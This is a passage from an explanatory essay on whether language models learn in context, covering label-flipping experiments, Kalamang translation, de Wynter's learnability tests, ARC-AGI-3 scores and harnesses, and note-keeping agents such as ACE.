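Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, showed one way in which a network could do this. Gradient descent is the usual method for training neural networks: measure the error, then adjust the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. For a linear puzzle with n examples, start from the guess that w is all zeros and take one step of size η. The new estimate is

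w₁ = (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and output of example i. Its prediction for a new input x is

w₁·x = (η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

The last expression adds up the examples' outputs, weighting each by how closely its input matches the new input. A simplified attention layer can calculate exactly this sum. Take the rule "multiply by 3", with the examples 1 → 3 and 2 → 6 and the new input 4. With η/n at 0.1, the first step gives w₁ = 1.5 and a prediction of 6. A second step, which another layer could carry out, gives w₂ = 2.25 and a prediction of 9, and further steps approach the correct answer of 12. When von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on such problems, the learned weights matched this construction, apart from differences that don't affect the calculation.

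In this case, the permanent weights contain a method for fitting rules, and the fitted rule exists only in the activations. A network can therefore acquire something new without changing its weights. This is also consistent with the Bayesian account. If w comes from a bell curve centred on zero and the outputs contain no noise, Bayesian inference and least squares give the same prediction, so gradient descent is one way of approaching the Bayesian answer.

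But these small networks show only what a transformer can do. Garg and colleagues' models trained only on linear rules, so they never had to identify the type of rule, which an assistant reading invoices must do first. The exact match with gradient descent also depends on a simplified form of attention, and a model trained on general text might use a different method, or several at once.

*Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) tested Pythia, a family of open models trained on ordinary text, on completing patterns that required no outside knowledge. The models did more than reproduce memorized text, but they didn't have a general procedure that worked regardless of the task. A theoretical study, *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), finds that training data with more rare and extreme cases helps a model pick out the right task but, when data is limited, makes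 it worse at generalizing to new tasks. According to the review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), in-context learning remains poorly understood, and experiments on it often contradict each other because the results depend so much on the settings.

### Random, flipped and meaningless labels

Experimenters can separate the two explanations by changing the examples. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 solved examples of tasks such as judging whether a review is positive or negative, but replaced the correct answers with random ones, so a review that praised a film might be labeled "negative". They tested six models, the largest being GPT-3, on 26 datasets.

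The random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Scores were still well above those without any examples. Other changes did more damage. Replacing the example texts with unrelated ones usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels in the normal way. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples helped mainly by showing the model what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and what format to use.

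This is good evidence that the prompt drove the models' behaviour in those tasks. But the models could already tell a good review from a bad one, so they had little to learn from correct labels. Testing whether a model can learn from labels requires a task where its existing knowledge gives the wrong answer or none at all.

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed every label in the examples, so that "positive" meant negative. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would score well below 50 per cent. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent with normal labels to 22.5 per cent with reversed ones. The small models hardly changed their answers, and even the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about the level of guessing. The 2022 result therefore depended partly on the models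 of the time.

Further training to follow instructions also affected the results. Google's PaLM scored as low as 31 per cent with reversed labels, but versions with this training never scored clearly below chance. The training also made them better at learning labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar". It seems to have strengthened both their ability to learn from examples and their reliance on what words normally mean, and normal meanings had the stronger effect when the two conflicted.

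In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) called the two abilities task recognition and task learning. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the look of the inputs and labels, then applying what the model already knows. Task learning means picking up a new pairing of inputs with labels. They measured recognition with random labels, and learning with labels that were numbers, letters or symbols whose meaning changed from one prompt to the next. Across 16 datasets, even the smallest models could recognize tasks. With eight examples, the smallest version of GPT-3 beat guessing by about 10 points on the recognition test, and adding examples or using a larger model raised this only a little. Task learning was weak in small models but improved with more examples and larger models.

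The largest version of GPT-3 shows the pattern on a dataset of tweets that may or may not be hate speech:

| Examples | True labels | Random labels | Meaningless labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 59% | 56% | 55% |
| 16 | 64% | 56% | 60% |
| 32 | 66% | 57% | 64% |

An extra 24 examples raised the score by one point when the labels were random, but by nine when the labels were meaningless numbers, because the examples then showed the model which number stood for which category.

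A model may learn very little in a test like this, though. If it already knows what hate speech is, it only has to learn whether 1 means "hateful" or "not hateful". With reversed labels, it only has to learn that they are swapped. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn either kind of label by relating the examples to concepts from its training, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition. Wei and colleagues' tests with lists of numbers are stronger evidence of new learning, because the largest models learned a dividing line between two groups that matched no familiar category.

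In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) also found that models could learn truly novel tasks from examples, and that their predictions almost always depended on the labels. But the models had trouble fully overcoming preferences from their training. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the ability to recognize a known task and the ability to learn a new one competed during training, and that in-context learning was worse where the competition was stronger.

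### Kalamang from a grammar book

A model must learn far more than one bit to translate a language it has never seen. Kalamang is spoken by fewer than 200 people in eastern Indonesia, and *Cartridges* (2025) notes that it has virtually no web presence. In a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book, a model is given a linguist's grammar of Kalamang in its context and has to translate between Kalamang and English. Early results were good enough to suggest that models could learn a language from a book.

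Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, tested which part of the book was responsible. They separated its grammar explanations from its example sentences and word pairs, which had English translations, and gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on its own. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how much a translation's words and letter sequences overlap with those of a correct translation.

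| Material in the context | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Example sentences and word pairs | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the example sentences, although they made up less than a fifth of the text. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book still scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues presented the examples more clearly, with a word-by-word analysis of each. They could also predict the scores from the share of the test's words that appeared anywhere in the context. This probably explains why the book's explanations helped even on their own, since they also contain Kalamang words. With a few relevant example sentences chosen for each word to be translated, the model scored 38.9 points into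 Kalamang, more than with the whole book.

A cue to an old skill can't fully explain the improvement from 11 to 34 points. Gemini could already translate, but it had no Kalamang vocabulary, so it must have got the words from its context. Yet it seems to have used the book mainly as a phrasebook. A student who understood the chapter on verb endings could apply it to a verb that wasn't in the examples, but Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that the models did this when translating.

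The models did make some use of grammatical information in other tasks, when the task directly required it and the information came in a convenient form. Gemini was best at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones when it had the book's examples and a standardized list of the language's features, such as its word order. The same combination gave the most accurate analyses of the parts of words.

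Results from later studies differ on how much grammar helps models. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026) cites work on Manchu in which dictionaries helped but grammar hardly did. It also cites work on invented languages in which models learned a measurable amount from grammatical descriptions but struggled with complex constructions.

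Their own experiment tested whether models can get better at using such material. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to translate other little-known languages using dictionary entries, example sentences and passages of grammar in its context. Their preferred method was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries an answer and receives a reward, here based on the quality of the translation. They then fixed the model's weights and tested it on five languages it had not been trained on, including Kalamang. Its average score rose from 0.18 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they trained the model on correct translations instead, the score fell to 0.09, although this method worked better than reinforcement learning on the languages in the training set.

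Training with the reward had given the model a way of using reference material that carried over to new languages. The experiment doesn't show whether the grammar passages helped, because the model always had them alongside the dictionary and the examples. Still, the result suggests that when a model makes poor use of the material in its context, the cause may be its training rather than a fixed limit of in-context learning.

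### De Wynter's nine tasks

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, takes the title question literally and starts from a mathematical definition. In 1984, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced "probably approximately correct" learning, which asks whether a learner's errors on new cases will be rare enough, with high enough probability. In de Wynter's version, a learner f sees examples from one source, P, and then faces a new set of cases, E, from another source, Q. It has learned the task if

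Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

Here error(f, E) is the share of cases it gets wrong, ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. Both ε and δ must be below one half, and the condition must hold whatever P and Q are.

The definition does not restrict how the learner works or where it stores what it has learned. A language model together with the examples in its prompt can therefore serve as f, and if it meets the condition, it has learned without any change to its weights. This means in-context learning can count as learning, but experiments are needed to show whether actual models meet the condition.

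De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine artificial tasks. Each model made 1.89 million predictions, with 0 to 100 examples in the prompt. Most of the tasks used strings of symbols, so that the models would have to rely on the examples rather than on general knowledge. The average in the table is for the kind of prompt and number of examples that worked best across the models.

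| Task | Best average | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 96% |
| Check that a path visits every point of a network once | 89% | 93% |
| Check a vending machine's final balance | 81% | 94% |
| Decide whether a string has an even number of zeros | 80% | 90% |
| Check that moves join two parts of a path through a maze | 77% | 83% |
| Check the result of adding and removing items on a stack | 73% | 92% |
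| Check that moves lead through a whole maze | 63% | 70% |
| Decide whether one string is another in reverse | 61% | 77% |
| Calculate a vending machine's final balance | 16% | 20% |

Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples, and the best averages mostly came with 50 to 100, far more than people usually put in a prompt. The differences between models and between prompt styles also shrank. When de Wynter replaced the written instructions with random words, the models did badly at first but nearly caught up once they had enough examples. The order of the examples made little difference. This suggests that the models were getting the task from the examples and not from a description they recognized.

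However, some of the improvement came from learning how to answer. On the task of joining two parts of a path, the average score rose from 9 per cent with two examples to 77 per cent with 100. Guessing would score about 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question, so misunderstanding mazes can't be the only reason the models scored 9 per cent. De Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as errors, and with two examples and no instructions, the models often didn't know which format to use. The rise from 50 to 77 per cent is better evidence that they learned something about the task itself.

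A control experiment confirmed how much in-context learning depends on earlier training. De Wynter gave several of the tasks to a small, untrained model with random weights. It produced gibberish and scored zero no matter how many examples it received.

The main evidence against robust learning came from changing the test cases while keeping the examples the same. For each task, de Wynter built five test sets that were progressively less like the examples. In the reversal task, the average string grew from 86 characters to 567. Accuracy tended to fall as the difference grew. It fell most steeply for chain-of-thought prompts, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, even though these prompts gave the best results on several tasks. Scores also differed widely between related tasks. The best averages on the pattern task and the whole-maze task were 31 points apart,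 although a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve both.

De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a real but weak form of learning. On this view, models pick up statistical regularities in the prompt without fully working out the rule that produced them. De Wynter attributes this weakness to the way language models work, one token after another, rather than to any particular model.

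### Whether this limits general learning

The experiment's standard is very demanding, so failing it doesn't by itself show that a system that learns only through its context can't be a general learner. In the usual form of Valiant's definition, the examples and the test cases come from the same source. De Wynter requires success on every other source as well. Decision trees and other simple learning programs, which do store what they learn, failed that test too. They got worse on the unfamiliar test sets in every task where de Wynter tried them except counting zeros. The best language model beat them on four of the five tasks where they were compared, even though they had 2,000 training examples and the language models had at most 100.

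The average decline was also fairly small. De Wynter reports it as a slope, which appears to mean percentage points per step from one test set to the next. If so, between the most and least familiar sets, accuracy fell by about 6 points with chain-of-thought prompts and by less than 2 with examples alone. These averages include prompts with very few examples, which did badly everywhere, so they may hide larger drops in particular tasks.

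Longer strings also make a rule harder to apply. A person who knows how to reverse a string would still make mistakes with 567 characters and no paper. Except in chain-of-thought prompts, the models had to answer within three tokens, which left no room to write out intermediate steps. A wrong answer could mean that the model had inferred the wrong rule or misapplied the right one, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between these.

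All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and de Wynter left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. De Wynter expects reasoning models to do better on these tasks but still to struggle with complex ones and with unfamiliar test cases. The argument that the whole approach shares this weakness rests largely on the fact that the four models' scores converged as the number of examples increased. But models of similar age could converge on a level that later ones exceed. In a similar earlier case, larger models followed examples with reversed labels, which smaller models had ignored.

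Theory doesn't rule out further improvement either. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, derive an upper limit on a model's errors in context. The limit depends on the quality of the examples, how far the new task departs from the model's training, and the model's capacity for in-context learning. Developers can improve that capacity before release, as Šnajdr and colleagues did on a small scale. Tong and colleagues also argue that writing out steps lets a model combine simple tasks it knows into more complex ones it has never seen. The model could then use many more rules than those it had seen whole, though de Wynter's results suggest that writing out steps can also tie a model more closely to the particular examples in its prompt.

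Any learner will have difficulty if its examples leave out what it needs to know. If the clerk's first ten invoices all come from domestic suppliers, they don't show how the firm books customs duty, and a model whose weights could change wouldn't learn it from them either. An assistant that could ask the clerk, or try an entry and see whether the accounts system rejected it, could get the missing example for itself. In the experiments on labels, Kalamang and the nine tasks, someone else chose the examples.

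## ARC-AGI-3: learning the rules of unfamiliar games

Someone playing an unfamiliar game without instructions has to find examples to learn from by pressing keys and seeing what happens. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 computer games that tests whether an AI system can do this in as few moves as a person. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Every leading model scored below 1 per cent at the time. In November, one model scored 100 per cent, although its weights didn't change while it played.

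### The games and the people who tested them

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and the designers avoided conventions such as green for "go". A language model receives each grid as text. At launch, the prompt included an instruction to try to win the game, but no explanation of what counted as winning.

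Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones require the player to combine rules learned along the way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model handled a maze with guards and moving patrols in a special run that let it write and run code. It started with a program for navigation, added one for combat and another for the patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

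Before accepting a game, the foundation had ten members of the public try it once, without instructions, at a test centre in San Francisco. A game qualified if at least two of the ten finished every level. So when the foundation says that humans can solve all the games, it doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

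### Counting actions

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, and thinking between actions is free. For each level, the foundation ranks the testers who finished it by their number of actions and takes the one in the middle as its baseline. An AI system's score for the level is then

(baseline actions ÷ system's actions)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the marks, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1 per cent. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, which can make up for slower play elsewhere in the same game. Later levels count for more: level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose a system finishes the first four levels of a six-level game:

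| Level (and weight) | Baseline actions | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 1.28 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | 50 | Not reached | 0% | 0 |

The weights add up to 21, so the score for this game is 4.03 ÷ 21, or about 19 per cent. That looks low for a system that finished two-thirds of the levels and never took more than twice as many actions as the baseline. The overall score is the average across all the games.

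A model that finishes only the introductory level of a six-level game, at the baseline speed, scores 1 ÷ 21, or nearly 5 per cent. At launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 averaged 0.5 per cent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2 per cent. In most games, they must have either failed the introductory level or taken many more moves than the baseline to finish it.

### Results from March to December 2026

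The foundation, usually called ARC Prize, now tests models with two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes of its own choosing during a game. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features the model's developer designed for managing long conversations. The scores below are for 55 "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' servers during testing.

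| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results the foundation released on 4 December. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists a score of 97.7 per cent for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. That is well above the model's standard score, so it presumably comes from the adapted harness.

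According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation made a small change to the standard test, updating its prompt after noticing that GPT and Gemini models behaved differently from others under the original. Opus 4.8 still scored only 1.5 per cent, so the new wording probably explains little of the later rise in scores.

### What the adapted harness changed

OpenAI had looked into the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse on these games than its successes in mathematics and commercial video games would suggest. Like other recent models, Sol writes out private reasoning before it acts. The standard harness discarded this reasoning after every move, though Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the conversation once it passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid takes up at least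 4,096 characters, so the conversation could hold about 40 pictures at most.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary instead of deleting them. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol finished all six levels.

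The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that its official scores use a common approach, without any company's special settings, so that comparisons are fair. In September, ARC Prize began publishing scores with and without those settings. Its post on Astra says the standard harness compares models under identical minimal conditions, while the adapted harness shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. Neither harness gives the model extra tools such as web search or code execution. Astra wrote programs for the maze game in a separate experiment.

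The comparison between the harnesses is good evidence that models learn during a game. Astra had the same weights in both, but it could draw on more of its own experience in one than in the other. If it had recognized each game from its training, losing its earlier thoughts should have done little harm. Some of the harm may have come from losing track of plans rather than rules, but the notes it wrote in the standard harness also contain rules. In a game with coloured mechanisms that grow and shrink, the note "9−=(39,4)" recorded which cell to click for a particular operation. Astra could not have learned this from the prompt, and it could hardly have known it before playing unless it had seen the game.

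### Whether a harness's contribution belongs to the model

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that Astra's high score is mostly due to the harness software. Its best evidence is that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapted harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard one. TNW also criticizes a popular comparison, which it had published itself, between Astra's 99.9 per cent in the adapted harness and Sol's 7.8 per cent in the standard one.

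That comparison was misleading, but the headline exaggerates in the opposite direction. In the standard harness, Astra still beat Sol by 55 points. With its reasoning kept and its old context summarized, Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games. With similar help, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent on the semi-private games at every effort level. The two sets of games differ in difficulty, but probably not by enough to explain this gap.

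How much credit the model deserves for its score depends on what the harness provides. To show this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying moves that people had made, so those people deserve the credit. A team at Duke University built a more serious harness, which helps a model search its record of past moves with code. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. ARC Prize concluded that harnesses engineered around some games don't reliably help with others, and so are a poor way to measure general ability.

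Kept reasoning and compaction are different because they add nothing about the games and only give the model back what it has already seen and thought. The human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so in this respect the adapted harness is closer to the conditions of the human test. ARC Prize argues similarly that runs with code tools shouldn't count, because the testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. It still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where the model has to decide what to write down. That is fair to expect of a general intelligence, but it means the standard harness tests note-taking as well as the ability to work out rules.

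Other harnesses are harder to judge. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness in which the model writes the rules of each game as a program, compares the program's predictions with what happens, and uses the program to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games with Schema, against 13.3 per cent in the standard harness. Zeng and colleagues gave it a second attempt at the games with low scores and kept the better result, which raised its score. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its own agent system raised Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent.

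With Schema, the model still has to discover what each object does, but people have told it how to investigate. It seems right to say that the whole system learned the games and that its designers supplied part of the method. Models may come to supply more of the method themselves, because ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from harnesses to become part of the models, as happened with writing out intermediate steps. Astra's notes suggest that this has begun, since in the standard harness it invented its own compact notation for each game's objects and rules. None of these harnesses changes the weights, so the results show that a system built around a fixed model can learn rules that nobody gave it.

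### Practice on similar games

The models may have had a lot of relevant practice before the test. ARC Prize suspects this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used grid puzzles with a few solved examples. A developer can have a model generate similar puzzles and solve them, check the answers, train the model on the correct solutions, and repeat this millions of times. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's usual number for each colour, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark. This strongly suggests its training data included similar puzzles.

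Private games make it much harder to memorize solutions. The foundation designed them to differ from the 25 public games, which are there mainly to show people the format. The semi-private games pass through the companies' servers, and although the companies agree not to keep them, ARC Prize accepts in its testing policy that some may leak over time. It checks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private games. The public games are the harder set according to the policy, but the easier one according to the original paper. Sol's scores of 13.3 per cent on public games and 7.8 per cent on semi-private ones fit the paper better. The comparison can also reveal little once a model scores close to 100 per cent on both sets.

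ARC Prize uses a further 55 fully private games for a competition whose winning programs can run offline. Tufa Labs won this year's competition with a score of 72.56 per cent, according to Faisal. Systems built for this competition should do better than general-purpose ones of the same size, so the result is better evidence of what is possible than of general intelligence. In a post on an earlier stage of the competition, ARC Prize (2026) mentions an entrant who found that results on the public games predicted leaderboard results poorly.

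Keeping the test games private doesn't rule out broad practice on other games. A model trained on thousands of invented games may have learned that some objects block a path, that others act as switches, and that testing each key once is useful. It would still have to learn which of these apply in a new game. On the Bayesian account of in-context learning, such a model starts with reasonable prior probabilities for many possible rules and needs only a few observations to choose among them.

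Action counts also don't distinguish quick learning from prior practice. In the adapted harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This rules out blind trial and error, which is close to the method used by the leading entries in a 2025 preview competition. But a beginner who reasons very well and an expert in similar games would both need few moves. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, the expert would get less credit for the same result. The benchmark doesn't adjust scores for prior practice and instead relies on the games being new.

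Telling the two apart would require details of the models' training, or new games of a kind that the models could not have practised. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the end of its training data, but that game is a sequel to one the model may have seen in training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. That is plausible, though strong reasoning could itself come from practice. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed that Astra builds symbolic models of the games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says he thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems in open-ended work.

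### More thinking for each move

Because thinking doesn't count as an action, a model could also make up for slow learning with a lot of computation. ARC Prize's cost figures for Astra help to test this:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapted score | Standard cost | Adapted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
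| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

In the standard harness, more effort generally brought a higher score, so thinking did help. But the highest-scoring run also cost the least, perhaps because a model that understands a game makes fewer moves. Scores were higher with the adapted harness, and where both harnesses led to a solution, the adapted one used 49 per cent fewer tokens, so extra computation can't explain the difference. With effort set to "none", Astra may still have worked things out in its visible replies, so those results don't show that it could play without thinking.

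The models still cost much more than people. The best run on 55 games cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. This matters to anyone who thinks intelligence includes efficient use of computing power, but it has less bearing on whether the model learned. Thinking can help a player get more out of each observation and, once the player knows the rules, plan whole sequences of moves, but it can't show what an unfamiliar button does before anyone has pressed it.

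### What happens after the game

A model in the standard harness can carry its notes from level to level, but only until the game ends. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the model plays its tenth game better than its first, or whether it would remember a game's rules a week later. The human testers, who played about nine games in a session, may well have improved with practice, but the benchmark doesn't measure that either. A model could score 100 per cent and still have to start again the next day, like the clerk's assistant.

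The games are also simpler than the clerk's firm. ARC Prize says that its benchmark has a narrow format, with fixed rules and definite goals, and that a perfect score isn't proof of AGI. Repeating an action in the same situation always gives the same result, whereas two clerks might correct the same invoice differently. According to Faisal, the foundation plans a successor for early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas.

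*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes a system that carries knowledge over from one run to another by having agents learn from one another. An agent using GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the public games, and a smaller model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, then scored 96.42 per cent using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. The smaller model had much less to discover, so its score is little evidence of how well it can learn an unfamiliar game. The result does show that one system can write down what it has learned about a game well enough for another to use.

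## Agents that write and reuse their own notes

A manual that one model writes for another could also be used by a later copy of the model that wrote it. Since at least 2023, researchers have built agents that take notes after each task and read them before the next. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes some early ones. Reflexion's agent comments on each attempt and reads the comment before trying again. ExpeL draws lessons from both successes and failures, and Agent Workflow Memory turns records of past work into reusable procedures.

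### How ACE builds its playbook

In Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), a fixed-weight model keeps a growing list of notes known as a playbook. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, divide the work among three roles and use the same model for all of them:

1. The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context, and marks which notes helped and which misled it.
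2. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt, including any error messages, and works out what there is to learn from it.
3. The Curator turns these lessons into short notes, which ordinary software adds to the playbook.
4. The Generator starts the next task with the updated playbook.

Each note has an identifier and two counters, one for how often the Generator marked it helpful and one for how often it marked it harmful. The software compares the notes' meanings and removes near-duplicates.

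Suppose the clerk's assistant works this way. It enters an invoice for office chairs, and the accounts system rejects it as a duplicate. The Reflector finds that the document was a payment reminder, with a new date and number but the same order number as an invoice already in the system. The Curator adds a note:

> Note 17 (helpful 0, harmful 0): Before entering an invoice, search for its order number. Reminders can have a new date and invoice number.

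A week later, a printer supplier sends a reminder. The assistant searches for the order number, finds the original invoice and leaves the reminder out. The note's helpful count goes up to 1. The next month, a supplier delivers one order in two parts and sends a real invoice for each. The assistant mistakes the second invoice for a reminder. Unless somebody points this out, the note stays as it is and the second invoice isn't paid. If somebody does, the harmful count goes up and the Curator can add an exception for part-deliveries.

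ACE adds and corrects individual notes because rewriting all the notes at once can ruin them. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen with Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system in which the model rewrites all its notes at each step. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step, the model cut them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent scored with no notes.

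### ACE's results

The main test was AppWorld, where an agent writes code to carry out tasks in simulated apps for email, files and so on. Two finance tests involved labelling items in company reports and calculating with financial formulas. The model was DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from 2025. In the comparison below, each system was prepared on one set of tasks and tested on another, so it couldn't succeed just by repeating saved answers. GEPA is a program that repeatedly revises a prompt's instructions based on past attempts.

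| Method | AppWorld | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 42.4% | 69.1% |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 46.0% | 69.6% |
| GEPA | 46.4% | 72.5% |
| ACE, without the correct answers | 57.2% | 77.1% |
| ACE, with the correct answers | 59.4% | 81.9% |

ACE did much better than the alternatives, even when the Reflector couldn't see the correct answers to the practice tasks. The same model played all three roles, so the improvement can't have come from a stronger model passing on its knowledge through the notes.

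Zhang and colleagues also had ACE update its playbook after each test task, which is closer to learning in deployment. ACE scored 59.5 per cent on AppWorld, against 51.9 per cent for Dynamic Cheatsheet, but it began with a playbook from the practice tasks. When it started with an empty playbook, it scored 56.1 per cent.

Notes made performance worse when feedback was poor. When ACE worked through the labelling test in this way without seeing the correct answers, its accuracy fell from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent. An AppWorld agent gets an error message if its code crashes, but a wrong label in a company report doesn't produce one. An assistant that files invoices would often lack feedback too, unless a clerk checked its work.

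Other researchers have been less impressed with ACE. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that the released software only adds notes and doesn't prune them effectively, so the paper's experiments capped the playbook at 100 entries. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* reports that ACE gained 8.6 per cent on an independent test, Continual Learning Bench, well below the gain of a system that kept its full history in context.

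### Past cases, saved programs and current products

ACE's notes are mostly advice, but an agent can also store programs it can rerun or full records of past tasks. *Experience Compression Spectrum* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places memories, skills and rules on a single scale by how much each compresses the original experience.

*ADAMEM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the less compressed end, which stores complete records of successful tasks. Most such systems look up a past case once, before the task begins, but this one can search again whenever the situation changes. The model then writes itself a short plan based on the cases it finds. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, this improved results by up to 13 per cent relative to systems that search only at the start. But the records came from an earlier collection phase, so the agent wasn't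 adding to them as it worked.

Saved programs can spare an agent from working through the same steps again. *Metis* (2026) compared them with written notes. On tasks that the agent could solve with either kind of memory or with none, it took 375 steps with no memory, 272 with written notes and 204 with saved code. On new tasks, however, it succeeded 73.3 per cent of the time with written notes, 63.3 per cent with no memory and only 53.3 per cent with saved code. On the tasks that the memories came from, code did nearly as well as notes, at about 76 per cent against 79. A program probably fixes details that written advice would leave open, which helps only while those details stay the same.

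Coding agents now combine several kinds of memory. According to the blog post *SWE-Bench-CL and the Continual Learning Gap* (2026), OpenAI's Codex uses a file of standing instructions that people maintain, memories that Codex writes and prunes on its own, and summaries of long conversations. Anthropic's Claude Code also summarizes long conversations automatically, according to *Continual Learning Bench*.

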